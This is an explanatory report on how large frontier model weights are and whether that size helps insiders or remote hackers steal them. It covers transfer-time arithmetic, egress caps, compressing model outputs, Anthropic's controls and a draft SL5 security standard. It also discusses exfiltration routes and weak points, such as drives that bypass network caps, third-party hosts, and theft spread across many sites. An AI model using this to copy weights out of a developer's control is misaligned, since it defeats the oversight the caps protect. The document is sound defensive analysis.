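# Does the size of frontier model weights make theft by insiders or theft by remote hackers more likely to succeed?

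## How large are the weights, and how long do they take to copy?

A large language model such as Claude, GPT or Kimi consists of a fixed sequence of calculations and a very long list of numbers, called weights, that those calculations use. Training adjusts the weights, over months and at great expense, until the calculations turn a prompt into a useful answer. After training, the weights stay the same and are stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone who has those files and suitable computers can run the model.

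The makers of most frontier models (the most capable at any given time) keep the weights secret. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell the models' answers and keep the weights on inference servers, the computers that run the models for users. A thief who copied the weights would have the model without paying to train it, and could run it where the developer couldn't monitor it. Security specialists call the unauthorised removal of data from its owner's systems exfiltration. Egress is any data leaving a protected network or data centre, and most of it is legitimate, such as the answers a chatbot sends to customers.

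Model weights are much larger than most secrets. A password takes up a few bytes and a contract perhaps a few hundred thousand, while a frontier model's weights take up between hundreds of gigabytes and several terabytes (a terabyte, or TB, is a trillion bytes). Developers have begun to use this size as a defence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists limits on outgoing bandwidth among the company's controls, because they make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. A remote hacker has to get the whole file through a connection limited in this way, whereas an employee might have the authority to move weights and a technician might be able to carry a drive out of the building. Whether size changes their relative chances of success depends first on how many bytes there are and how fast they can be moved.

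### Why a copy is enough

The clearest evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the files for anyone to download. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* on 27 July that seven providers already offered it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. Most charged the same price as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $15 per million of output. A company that had no part in training K3 could sell access to it within days, or hours, of getting the file.

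Such a company does need powerful hardware. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's page in Dell's online catalogue, lists the XE9780, a data-centre server with Nvidia's B300 chips, as the compatible machine. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a news item on the Chinese technology site ITHome, writes that K3's successor is far easier to download than to run, and that a single machine with consumer graphics cards has almost no chance of running it. So a lone thief could hold a frontier model and have no way to use it. A government, a large company or anyone able to rent the servers would not have that problem.

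Someone who stole a closed model would also lack the manual and ready-made software that come with a public release, so they would probably want the developer's serving code too. That code is tiny compared with the weights and would add almost nothing to the copying time.

### From parameters to bytes

Each individual weight is a parameter, and developers usually describe a model's size by how many parameters it has. The size of the file also depends on the bits per parameter, the average storage used for each weight:

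file size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Uncompressed weights usually take up 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, so a model with 1 trillion parameters takes up 2 TB. The same model takes up 1 TB at 8 bits per parameter and 0.5 TB at 4 bits.

The formula slightly underestimates the size of Kimi K3's weights. Moonshot AI says the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses a 4-bit number format called MXFP4, which gives 1.4 TB. Willison reports that the download on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, was 1.56 TB, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. Part of the difference arises because MXFP4 adds a shared 8-bit scaling factor to every block of 32 numbers, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per parameter. The rest is presumably due to a small share of the weights that Moonshot kept at higher precision.

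Moonshot trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onward and released it in that form, so the 4-bit version is the full model. For a model built this way, the 16-bit figure is about 3.6 times what a thief would need to take. A thief might also shrink the weights further by rounding them more coarsely, with some loss of quality.

The number of parameters a model uses for each token can understate how much a thief must copy. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it activates only a few of its many internal blocks for each token, in this case 16 out of 896. It uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters on a given token, under 4 per cent. This makes the model much cheaper to run, but a thief who wants a working copy still needs all 2.8 trillion parameters, because different tokens use different blocks.

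### How large the models of 2026 are

The largest open-weight models now have between 1.6 and 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, on 5 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Its download page, Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the same number as K3, and 问舟 puts the weights at about 5.6 TB in 16-bit form and 1.4 TB at 4 bits. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.65 trillion parameters according to NVIDIA (2026), which released a version of it in August. Before K3 came out, V4-Pro and LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, were the largest Chinese models, with about 1.6 trillion parameters each, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. The same article reports that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, is working on a model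 with 2.7 trillion.

Nobody outside the companies has figures this good for closed models. Anthropic's "multi-terabyte" is the best available because it comes from the developer, and it implies at least 2 TB. However, Anthropic did not give a parameter count, a precision or the name of a model with it. Anthropic's most capable model at the time was Claude Opus 4.6, and several stronger ones have followed.

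Elon Musk has reportedly been more specific about xAI's Grok models. A reader's comment on the post *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), by Rinberg, Carrell, Henniger and colleagues, cites Musk as saying that Grok 3 and Grok 4 have 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5, then unreleased, has 6 trillion. The post roughly approximated a frontier model's size as 1 TB. The commenter thought 1 to 10 TB was a better range, and the post's author largely agreed.

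Outsiders have also tried to infer the size of closed models from their behaviour. A model has to store obscure facts, such as the founding year of a minor museum, because it cannot work them out by reasoning, and storing them takes parameters. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) put 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity to open-weight models of known size, fitted a line relating their accuracy to the logarithm of their parameter count, and used it to estimate closed models' sizes from their scores on the same questions. By these estimates, several closed models are plausibly larger than any open one. The 90 per cent prediction interval runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times it.

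An earlier version of the paper gave point estimates, including 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but they did not hold up in a replication by two reviewers. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* found that Li's code rounded negative scores up to zero, which raised small models' scores and distorted the fitted line, and that about 9 per cent of the questions were ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems lowered the GPT-5.5 estimate to about 1.5 trillion, though the reviewers had little confidence in that figure either. In reply, Li re-ran the calculation under different scoring choices, got estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion for GPT-5.5, and conceded that the method could not yet reliably size closed models. The estimates therefore support only an order of magnitude, which is trillions of parameters rather than hundreds of billions or hundreds of trillions.

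The highest estimate is a guess of about 10 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. A LessWrong commentator assumed this size in *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain* and checked it against the model's prices and likely hardware costs. The prices were consistent with other claims about Anthropic's profit margins, but this is weak support because a different size with a different margin could also fit them.

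The table converts all these counts into terabytes with the formula above.

| Model | Parameters | At 4 bits | At 8 bits | At 16 bits | Basis for the count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.65 trillion | 0.83 TB | 1.65 TB | 3.3 TB | Published |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB (actual file 1.56 TB) | 2.8 TB | 5.6 TB | Published |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | 2.8 TB | 5.6 TB | Published |
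| Grok 5 | 6 trillion | 3 TB | 6 TB | 12 TB | Musk, at second hand |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.5 to 10.4 trillion | 0.75 to 5.2 TB | 1.5 to 10.4 TB | 3 to 21 TB | Disputed estimates |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 10 trillion | 5 TB | 10 TB | 20 TB | A commentator's guess |

Two terabytes is a reasonable round estimate for the size of the weights a thief would target at the end of 2026. It matches the low end of Anthropic's phrase and is slightly larger than the largest open-weight file of known size. Ten terabytes is a reasonable estimate for a very large model stored at 8 bits per weight.

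### Training checkpoints and the spread of copies

During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, snapshots from which they can resume if a machine fails. A checkpoint is several times larger than the finished model because it also stores data needed only for training. Commonly, it holds a 32-bit copy of each weight and two 32-bit running averages used to calculate that weight's next adjustment. That makes 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 TB for a model with 1 trillion parameters, compared with 2 TB for the finished weights at 16 bits. Some newer training methods keep only one running average and need about 8 bytes per parameter.

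A thief who wants to run the model doesn't need the running averages, which matter only for continuing the training run from exactly that point. The large size of checkpoints therefore protects the model less than it seems to. The smallest complete target is the finished weights in the most compact form the developer uses.

Copies of the weights are kept on the training cluster and in its storage and backups. Every group of inference servers also needs a copy, since a server can only answer from weights in its own memory, and a model with millions of users needs many such groups. According to the model inventory in Anthropic's report, customers could reach Claude Opus 4.6 through Anthropic's own service and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A government version, Claude Gov, ran in Amazon's separate clouds for secret and top-secret work. The inventory does not give the number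 of copies or their locations. But a thief needs only one copy, and serving a model from four companies' data centres means having weights in all of them, near four companies' staff.

### How long a copy takes over a network

The time to move a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection:

time in seconds = size in bits ÷ rate in bits per second

File sizes are given in bytes and network speeds in bits per second. A byte is eight bits, so two terabytes is 16 trillion bits. Copying that much over a link of 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), or 100 billion bits per second, takes 160 seconds.

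| Speed of the connection | Time for 2 TB | Time for 10 TB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 Gbit/s | 160 seconds | 13 minutes |
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 22 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 1.9 days | 9.3 days |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 93 days |

The times in the table are best cases. Real transfers lose some speed to overhead and other traffic, and they can go no faster than the slowest stage of the path, whether that is a disk, a router or the receiving end. A real theft might take twice as long or more, which would still be minutes at 100 Gbit/s.

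The first two rows are ordinary speeds inside a data centre. A new inference server must load the weights before it can answer anything, which would take 18 days at 10 Mbit/s, so operators who start and restart servers all the time need links that move terabytes in minutes. An intruder who can read the weights and has an unrestricted link of that kind to the outside could copy out all 2 TB in minutes, and a model five times larger would add only minutes.

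The size of the weights starts to matter in the lower rows. Each tenfold cut in speed multiplies the copying time by ten, and somewhere between 1 Gbit/s and 10 Mbit/s the theft goes from taking hours to taking weeks. This delay depends on someone holding the speed down at the network boundary with an egress cap, an enforced limit on how much data may leave per second or per day. Uncertainty about closed models' sizes also matters more at low speeds. Published estimates for GPT-5.5 at 8 bits range from 1.5 to 10.4 TB, which would take two to fourteen minutes to copy at 100 Gbit/s, but two weeks to more than three months at 10 Mbit/s.

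### How long a copy takes onto a drive or a card

Copying weights to portable storage avoids the network boundary, but is limited by the device's capacity and write speed. The SDXC standard, which covers full-size and fingernail-size memory cards, allows up to 2 TB. A card's printed speed class guarantees a minimum sustained write speed, which is 30 megabytes per second (MB/s) for class V30 and 90 MB/s for class V90. Makers of portable solid-state drives advertise a maximum speed instead. The two drives in the table are Samsung models from 2023, so the best drives available to shoppers in 2026 are at least as large and fast.

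| Medium | Capacity | Write speed | Time to write 2 TB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SDXC card, class V30 | up to 2 TB | at least 30 MB/s | 18.5 hours at most |
| SDXC card, class V90 | up to 2 TB | at least 90 MB/s | 6.2 hours at most |
| Samsung T5 EVO portable drive | up to 8 TB | up to 460 MB/s | 72 minutes at best |
| Samsung T9 portable drive | up to 4 TB | up to 2,000 MB/s | 17 minutes at best |

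Many solid-state drives can't sustain their maximum speed while copying 2 TB, because they write quickly only until a small fast area is full and then slow down, sometimes severely. If the fastest drive in the table fell to a quarter of its advertised speed, the copy would take a little over an hour instead of 17 minutes. The cards write slowly but at a predictable speed, and those in the faster class tend to hold less than the standard permits.

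Even so, Kimi K3, at 1.56 TB, would fit on one card of the maximum capacity. A 10 TB model would need two of the 8 TB drives. The slowest card in the table writes at 30 MB/s, or 240 Mbit/s, which is 24 times the 10 Mbit/s in the bottom row of the network table.

Someone who copies 2 TB onto a drive and has it outside the building 24 hours later has moved the data at an average of 185 Mbit/s. If the network lets data out faster than that, carrying a drive saves no time. If the network limits outgoing data to well below that rate, carrying the drive is much faster, provided that the machine allows writing to it and nobody finds it at the door. For 10 TB over the same 24 hours, the break-even rate is about 930 Mbit/s, so a larger model widens the range of network speeds at which carrying is quicker.

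That advantage lasts only while the weights fit on storage a person can carry. The LessWrong post with the guess about Mythos 5 also describes a hypothetical 2028 model with 240 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights would take up 120 TB and fill fifteen of the 8 TB drives. An unrestricted 100 Gbit/s link would transfer them in under three hours.

### Four routes to the weights

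The arithmetic applies to everyone, but not every thief has the same choice of links. Four kinds of theft are worth keeping apart.

A remote attacker is an outsider who reaches the weights only through networks, by hacking or with stolen credentials. Everything this attacker takes has to go out over the network, so the whole network table applies, including any cap the defender has set on outbound traffic.

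A privileged insider is someone whose job gives them authorised access to systems that store, move or run the weights, such as an engineer who copies models between data centres. Large transfers are part of their normal work, and some help decide where the weights may go.

A physical insider is someone whose job involves physical contact with the machines, such as a data-centre technician, whether or not they are allowed to log in. The table of drives and cards shows this person's limits, although reading the data on a server takes much more than physical access to it.

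Hybrid theft combines an insider's help or credentials with copying the weights out over a network. An employee might knowingly open a path for an outside group, perhaps after a bribe. Some real cases will be hard to classify, because a hacker who steals an employee's password fits the descriptions of hybrid theft and remote attack equally well.

Anthropic's stronger tier of protection aims to stop unsophisticated insiders and most attackers without state backing. It does not cover state attackers with novel techniques or "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people with standing access to the systems that handle its weights, or the ability to ask for temporary access. Because this definition depends on access rather than skill, it covers every privileged insider and may also cover some physical insiders. Anthropic limits outgoing bandwidth because its weights run to several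 terabytes, but it does not claim that this or any of its other controls would stop an employee who works with the weights.

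## How can a cap on outgoing data keep the weights in?

An inference server has to send answers to customers, so the developer can't cut its connection to the outside. But the answers are small compared with the weights. A 500-word answer takes up about 3,000 bytes as plain text, and 2 TB of weights is as large as nearly 700 million such answers. If the developer caps outgoing data slightly above what the answers need, a thief has to send the weights out within that limit.

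Ryan Greenblatt set out this argument in February 2024 in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He assumes the attacker has already taken over every inference server. The cap still holds because it is enforced on the cable leaving the data centre, where all outgoing data is counted. If the cap is 100 GB a day, nobody can take more than that, however skilled they are and whatever flaw let them in.

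A cap is also much easier to check than the security of a whole data centre. In the discussion under *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, the post's author points out that a rate limit can be written in fewer than 200 lines of code or set by the capacity of the wire. Greenblatt suggests splitting the signal in the outgoing fibre so that several independent devices count the same traffic, and using cables that physically can't carry data quickly. All of this assumes the thief can't get the limit raised, which is safer to assume of an outsider than of some employees.

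A cap delays theft by the size of the secret divided by the amount of data the cap lets out per day. The same post considers a company that runs a public model with its own private adapter, a file of adjustments that specialises the model for one kind of work. Such a file might take up 10 to 200 MB. The author surveyed roughly 20 colleagues in AI safety about their usage and estimated that a team's AI use sends out about 0.7 GB a day. A cap at that level would let the adapter out in between 20 minutes and seven hours, whereas 2 TB of weights would take almost eight years. A frontier developer needs a far higher cap, though, because it serves millions of people.

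### Greenblatt's calculation

A cap would be a complete barrier if a model sent out less data over its whole working life than its weights contain. Greenblatt thought this was possible for a developer's best model because of how developers split their spending between training and running models. Training costs depend on the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, while running costs depend on the number of parameters times the number of tokens the model handles for users. A developer that expected to spend far more on running its best model than on training it would do better to train a better one. Greenblatt therefore expected the tokens handled in use to be at most ten or a hundred times the training tokens. According to the Chinchilla scaling laws, which DeepMind published in 2022, the most efficient training run uses about 20 tokens per parameter.

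Suppose a model is trained on 20 tokens per parameter and handles the same number for its users over its life. Most of these are prompts, which are incoming data and don't count against the cap. If a tenth are answers and each token compresses to one bit, the model sends out 2 bits per parameter, half the size of weights stored at 4 bits. With a hundred times as much use, it sends out fifty times the size of the weights. So a cap that leaves room for the model's answers could block theft of the full weights entirely or not at all, depending on how heavily people use the model. Greenblatt called the ratio of data sent out to weight size the main source of uncertainty and thought that developers could estimate it better from their private data.

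Some design choices help the defender. Mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K3 have a lot of parameters for the amount of computing they do. Reasoning hidden from the user can stay inside the data centre, as can rejected drafts when a model writes several answers and picks the best. But developers train some cheaper models on far more data than Chinchilla recommends, so that a small model can serve huge numbers of people. Greenblatt gave GPT-3.5 Turbo as a probable example and expected a cap to protect such models less well.

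Greenblatt compared the weights of a hypothetical GPT-6 with the text it would produce if it wrote a short book for every person on Earth. Greenblatt assumed that GPT-4's compressed weights are 1 TB and that each new generation has ten times as many parameters, which puts GPT-6 at 100 TB. Eight billion books of 100,000 tokens each make 8 × 10^14 tokens. At 0.1 bits per token after compression, the books take up about 10 TB, so a thief who replaced every book with stolen data would still have only a tenth of the model.

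As a check, Greenblatt used Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI generates about 100 billion words a day. If GPT-4 produced a tenth of those words and output grew tenfold with each generation, GPT-6 would produce about 2 × 10^14 tokens in six months, a quarter of the imaginary library.

Two of the assumptions now look too favourable. Models haven't grown as fast as the calculation assumed, and even the highest guess for a 2026 model is between 5 and 20 TB, well short of 100 TB. The figure of 0.1 bits per token was also a hope. Fabien Roger tested the idea for Greenblatt's post with Pythia, a family of small open models, by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one and measuring how well it predicted the larger one's answers. The answers needed less than 1 bit per token, and this figure fell as both models grew, but according to the post, 0.1 is unlikely without further measures. At 1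 bit per token, the eight billion books take up 100 TB, twenty times the size of a 5 TB model.

Greenblatt gave the proposal about a 25 per cent chance of cheaply ensuring that thieves would have to get past the data centre's physical security to take the weights. He gave about 60 per cent to the weaker claim that compressing answers and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence even without strong guarantees. These are personal estimates; he says he is not a security expert, and no expert had reviewed the post. Later information about model sizes and compression makes the first outcome less likely for a model with many customers. It barely weakens the second claim, which requires only that the measures delay thieves long enough to be worthwhile.

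A cap can also be useful when total output is much larger than the weights, because a thief would struggle to use all of the outgoing capacity. Customers are waiting for the answers that fill it, and someone may notice if many are missing or strange. Greenblatt also suggests making the pieces of a slow theft hard to fit together. A developer can reorder a network's neurons and change their connections to match without changing the network's answers. If the developer did this regularly, pieces copied before and after a reordering wouldn't fit together, and the thief would have to work out the new order or copy more data.

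However, an intruder who controls the servers can still use the model on them. Greenblatt considers this much less bad than losing the weights, because the developer can eventually find the intruder and shut them out, but such use could still do great harm.

### How much text developers send out

Greenblatt compared the weights with a model's lifetime output. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* instead estimates how long a cap would delay a thief. It estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and compares this with a model of about 1 TB. A cap set at that level would therefore delay the thief by about one day.

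The estimate starts from OpenRouter, which handled about 7 trillion tokens a week in November 2025, or 1 trillion a day. The post assumes that half of these were output and that OpenAI produces four times as much as OpenRouter. At 2 bytes per token, that should give 4 TB a day, but the post gets 1 TB because it counts a trillion 2-byte tokens as 500 GB instead of 2 TB. The post also says that half is probably too high a share for output, and a commenter who looked at OpenRouter's figures thought a tenth was more plausible. Using a tenth gives 0.8 TB a day, which rounds to the post's 1 TB.

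The same commenter collected figures for other companies. The table shows how long a thief would need to send out 2 TB of weights if the channel could carry exactly as much data as each company's output, at 2 bytes per token. Where a figure combines input and output, the table counts one-tenth of it as output.

| Traffic | Tokens per day | Output per day | Time for 2 TB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
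| OpenAI, early 2024 (output only) | about 130 billion | 0.27 TB | 7.5 days |
| OpenRouter, November 2025 | 1 trillion | 0.2 TB | 10 days |
| OpenAI's API without ChatGPT, October 2025 | 8.64 trillion | 1.7 TB | 28 hours |
| Google, July 2025 | about 33 trillion | 6.7 TB | 7 hours |

Google's traffic had doubled in the two months before July 2025. The commenter assumed that it kept doubling every two months, which would make it sixteen times as large by early 2026, or over 100 TB a day. One doubling is weak evidence that four more followed, but traffic has clearly grown faster than model size. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is no larger than K3.

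These totals make a cap look weaker than it would be in practice, because they include every model a company runs. Much of Google's traffic presumably comes from small models that can run outside the cap. A cap around the most capable model has to allow for only that model's answers, which the public figures don't list separately.

Even a loose cap matters when comparing insiders and remote hackers, though. If a developer limited a site to 1 TB a day, data would leave over the network at an average of at most 93 Mbit/s, even without compressing the model's answers. Someone who carries 2 TB out on a drive within 24 hours moves data at twice that rate.

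### Several data centres, busy hours and pictures

A large developer spreads its traffic over many sites, and each can have its own cap. If Google's 6.7 TB a day in July 2025 came evenly from ten data centres, each would need to send out only about 0.7 TB a day. Each site still holds a full copy of the weights, so a thief confined to one site would need three days instead of seven hours to take 2 TB. The commenter's estimate for 2026 was 1 to 10 TB of output per data centre per day, the same range as for the size of the weights. On those figures, stealing a model from one site could take from 2.4 hours to ten days.

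This advantage disappears if the thief gets into all ten sites and takes a different tenth of the weights from each. The post describes an extreme version, where an attacker controls 10,000 servers and each leaks a ten-thousandth of the model. Limits on individual servers would do little against this. Site-wide caps matter more, because their sum determines how fast someone with access to every site could extract the weights.

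Traffic also rises and falls during the day, and a cap set at the average would cut off customers at busy times. The post's author suggests a standard method called token bucket rate limiting, in which a "token" is a unit of permission to send data. Tokens build up at a steady rate to a fixed maximum, and sending data uses them up. Tokens left unused overnight can then cover a busy morning while the daily total stays fixed. The author expects such allowances to change the estimates by less than a factor of ten.

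Another commenter objected that a thief could hardly use the whole channel, because someone would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. The author agreed that a thief was unlikely to use all of it, but replied that the time needed grows in proportion, so a thief who can use only a tenth of the channel needs ten times as long. He divided thefts into those that finish before any person can react, those that take days or weeks, and those that take so long, perhaps two years, that newer models have made the stolen one unimportant. On this view, a cap turns the first kind of theft into the second, and the developer must still detect the theft and stop it.

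Pictures, speech and video would need a much higher cap than text. A 1 MB picture takes up as much data as more than 300 text answers of 500 words each. A minute of speech contains about 150 words, or 900 bytes of text, but takes up around 240,000 bytes as compressed audio at 32 kbit/s. A minute of video at 5 Mbit/s takes up 37.5 MB. A service that sent out 10 million 1 MB pictures a day would need a daily cap of at least 10 TB, and at that rate someone could copy out a 2 TB model in under five hours.

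Developers can keep some audio and image data from crossing the boundary. If the protected model writes a script and a less valuable speech model outside reads it aloud, only the text has to cross. A separate image model outside can likewise draw pictures from a written description. This doesn't work for a single model that produces sound and images directly. For that kind of output, the developer could set up a separate boundary with a higher cap and keep the best weights out of it.

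### Compressing the answers

The other way to tighten a cap is to compress the answers before they leave. Greenblatt's design has an inner data centre, which holds the valuable model, and an outer one, which serves customers. Both hold a copy of a weaker model that the developer wouldn't much mind losing, such as an older or openly published one. The strong model generates an answer, the inner data centre compresses it using the weak model, and the outer data centre uses the same weak model to restore the text. The compressed answer is small because the weak model can predict most of what the strong one will write.

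Arithmetic coding uses these guesses to shorten the message. It represents the whole answer as a position on a line from 0 to 1. The sender divides the line among all possible first tokens, giving each a stretch as wide as the probability the weak model assigns it. The sender keeps the actual token's stretch, divides it among the possible second tokens in the same way, and repeats this until the answer ends. It then sends just enough binary digits to identify the final stretch. The receiver makes the same predictions with its own copy of the weak model, divides the line in the same way and reads off the tokens.

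A token to which the weak model gave probability p takes log2(1/p) bits to send. If it gave the next three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, these multiply to 0.36, and the three tokens together take about 1.5 bits. Without prediction, each would take about 17 bits, enough to pick one entry from a vocabulary of 100,000. Unlikely tokens take more bits, about 10 at a probability of one in a thousand, so Greenblatt suggests training the weak model to imitate the strong one, and training the strong one to stay close to the weak one's predictions when this doesn't make its answers worse.

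When answers are this small, the data added to each message to deliver it becomes a significant part of the traffic. Customers want to see an answer as the model writes it, so it has to be sent in many short messages. Greenblatt suggests sending ten tokens at a time for each of 128 customers in a batch, which at 0.1 bits per token would come to little more than 100 bits. The header of an ordinary internet packet, which contains the addresses, is longer than that, so the design would need its own protocol with smaller headers.

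*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured how far real answers can be compressed. Two of the five authors work at Anthropic. The researchers used Mistral 7B, a small open model, to compress conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real chats with language models. The text shrank to 18 per cent of its original size, or to 9 per cent with a separate adapter for each of ten topics, such as programming or fiction. In practice a system has to choose the adapter from the customer's question alone, and with that restriction the text shrank to 10 per cent. A second set of chats, WildChat, gave similar results.

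These percentages assume about 15 bits for each uncompressed token, so 9 per cent is roughly 1.3 bits per token, or 13 times the 0.1 bits in Greenblatt's calculation. But Mistral was trained on the chats in general rather than to imitate one particular strong model, so a developer that followed Greenblatt's full design could probably do better.

Outgoing text can be compressed further if its exact wording doesn't have to be preserved. Rinberg and colleagues had Claude Opus solve competition maths problems, then rewrite each solution as briefly as possible while keeping enough to infer the answer. One plain solution compressed to 7.3 per cent of its original size, one rewritten solution to 3.9 per cent, and the best of ten rewritten solutions to 3.4 per cent. The rewritten solutions were about a quarter as long, but without stock phrases they were harder to predict and so compressed less well,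 which left a net saving of about half. Choosing the most compressible solution changed accuracy by only a few percentage points. The study didn't measure whether people found the shorter solutions as clear.

### Ten bits per answer

The most extreme scheme in the paper works like the game Twenty Questions. A small model outside the boundary, Claude Haiku, tries to solve the customer's problem. It then asks ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, such as whether a particular step is correct. Opus, inside the boundary, answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. The questions don't have to cross the boundary, because the inner data centre can run its own copy of Haiku to work out what they will be. Only the ten answers go out, at one bit each, instead of a full response of several thousand bits or more.

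*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* converts the results into days of delay for a model with 1 TB of weights that produces 1 TB of uncompressed answers a day.

| Treatment of the answers | Tested on | Size after compression | Days to steal 1 TB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 100% | 1 |
| Arithmetic coding | Chats | 18% | 5 |
| Arithmetic coding with topic adapters | Chats | 9 to 10% | 10 |
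| Brief rewriting, then arithmetic coding | Competition maths | 3.4 to 3.9% | 20 |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | Maths, science and code | 0.06 to 0.37% | 250 |

The post rounds its figures down. At 3.9 per cent, for instance, the delay would be nearly 26 days. The rows also come from different kinds of text, so part of the increase from 10 to 20 days comes from the change from chats to maths. Each delay doubles for 2 TB of weights and falls to a tenth for a site that sends out 10 TB a day. At such a site, a thief could take 2 TB in two days even with topic adapters.

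The 250-day figure is the least reliable, and according to the post, the scheme isn't ready for production. On problems that Haiku got wrong and Opus got right, Opus's ten answers led Haiku to a correct solution 23 to 72 per cent of the time on the easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 per cent on the harder ones. Much of this improvement didn't depend on Opus. As a control, the researchers had Haiku answer its own questions, and it did at least as well as with Opus's answers on three of the eight benchmarks. The largest benefit from Opus was nine percentage points, on geometry. The test also favoured the scheme, because Opus could see the correct answer while it replied, which it couldn't do with a customer's new question. Rinberg and colleagues didn't test open-ended work such as writing or advice.

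The researchers propose to fall back on ordinary compression whenever the questions fail, and this quickly raises the average compressed size. Suppose ten-bit answers work for half of all requests, at 0.4 per cent of the original size, and the other half need topic adapters, at 10 per cent. The average is then 5.2 per cent, which gives a delay of 19 days. Even if ten-bit answers worked for nine requests in ten, the delay would be about 74 days, because the remaining tenth would make up most of the outgoing data.

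All the methods that rely on a shared model also need both copies to make exactly the same predictions. The same model can give slightly different numbers on different chips, or when it handles a different batch of requests. With arithmetic coding, one small mismatch can garble everything after it. Rinberg and colleagues suggest restarting the code at regular intervals so that an error spoils only one block, but they describe reliable decoding across different machines as an open problem. A developer could use identical hardware on both sides, but would lose some flexibility.

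Thieves can also compress the weights before sending them. Weights compress much less than text does, so compression helps the defender more. The delays in the table assume that the thief has to move the full 1 TB, so compressing the weights would shorten them.

### Anthropic's controls

Anthropic has used egress caps since at least May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its stronger ASL-3 protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes more than 100 new security controls, most of them established practice at other careful companies. It calls the egress controls more unusual and "experimental", and their first version "preliminary". Anthropic hoped to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had otherwise broken deep into its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights before someone detected the theft. This implies that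 the limits weren't yet that low.

To set a cap, Anthropic first had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, and it says this also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. According to its accompanying announcement, security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic treats the caps as preparation for a possible move to air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection.

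By February 2026, Anthropic no longer called the controls preliminary, though it still claimed only that they slow a theft and make it easier to detect. It hasn't published how high the cap is or how much traffic passes through it, so outsiders can't work out whether the delay is hours or months.

Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August. The report still lists egress limits among ten controls, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten from the public version without saying which six, so the egress limits may have known weaknesses that the public version omits. The blogger also reports Anthropic's warning that the weights are getting harder to defend as new computing capacity comes online at providers with uneven security.

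A thief will choose the copy of the weights with the loosest egress cap, and a cap at Anthropic's own boundary can't protect a copy in another company's data centre. Anthropic requires companies that host its models to have equivalent security, according to its 2025 report, which gives audit logs, penetration tests and approval for access as examples. The examples don't include egress caps, but the list isn't exhaustive, so hosts may well have them.

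### A hardware limit around the weights

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the strictest design. It is a first draft from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from frontier developers. SL5 is Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. It means protection that could plausibly stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The draft compares such operations to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

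Under the draft, unencrypted weights may exist only inside a weight enclave, a small isolated zone within a network that has no outside connections. Hardware limits the rate at which data can leave the enclave. Developers must also monitor the traffic, but the hardware limit still applies if monitoring fails. The draft suggests ways to work within a low limit, such as removing a model's reasoning from its answers, summarising results before they leave, and moving data-heavy work into the enclave. A strong model inside could also write research plans for weaker models outside to carry out.

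According to the draft, all this assumes models "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". Where this is false, a developer needs other controls, which the draft doesn't specify. The assumption is more plausible for the task force's main use case, a company whose models do AI research internally, than for a public chatbot. Such a company could keep its best model away from customers altogether.

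Thiergart and colleagues leave the limit open, to be set by the size of the model and the expected attacker. The compression post's author thought a theft would no longer matter after two years. For 2 TB to take that long to send out, the cap would have to be about 2.7 GB a day, or 0.25 Mbit/s. At 1.3 bits per token, that allows about 17 billion tokens of compressed text a day. A research organisation could do a great deal with that, but it is only about 2 per cent of the output listed in the table for OpenAI's API in October 2025.

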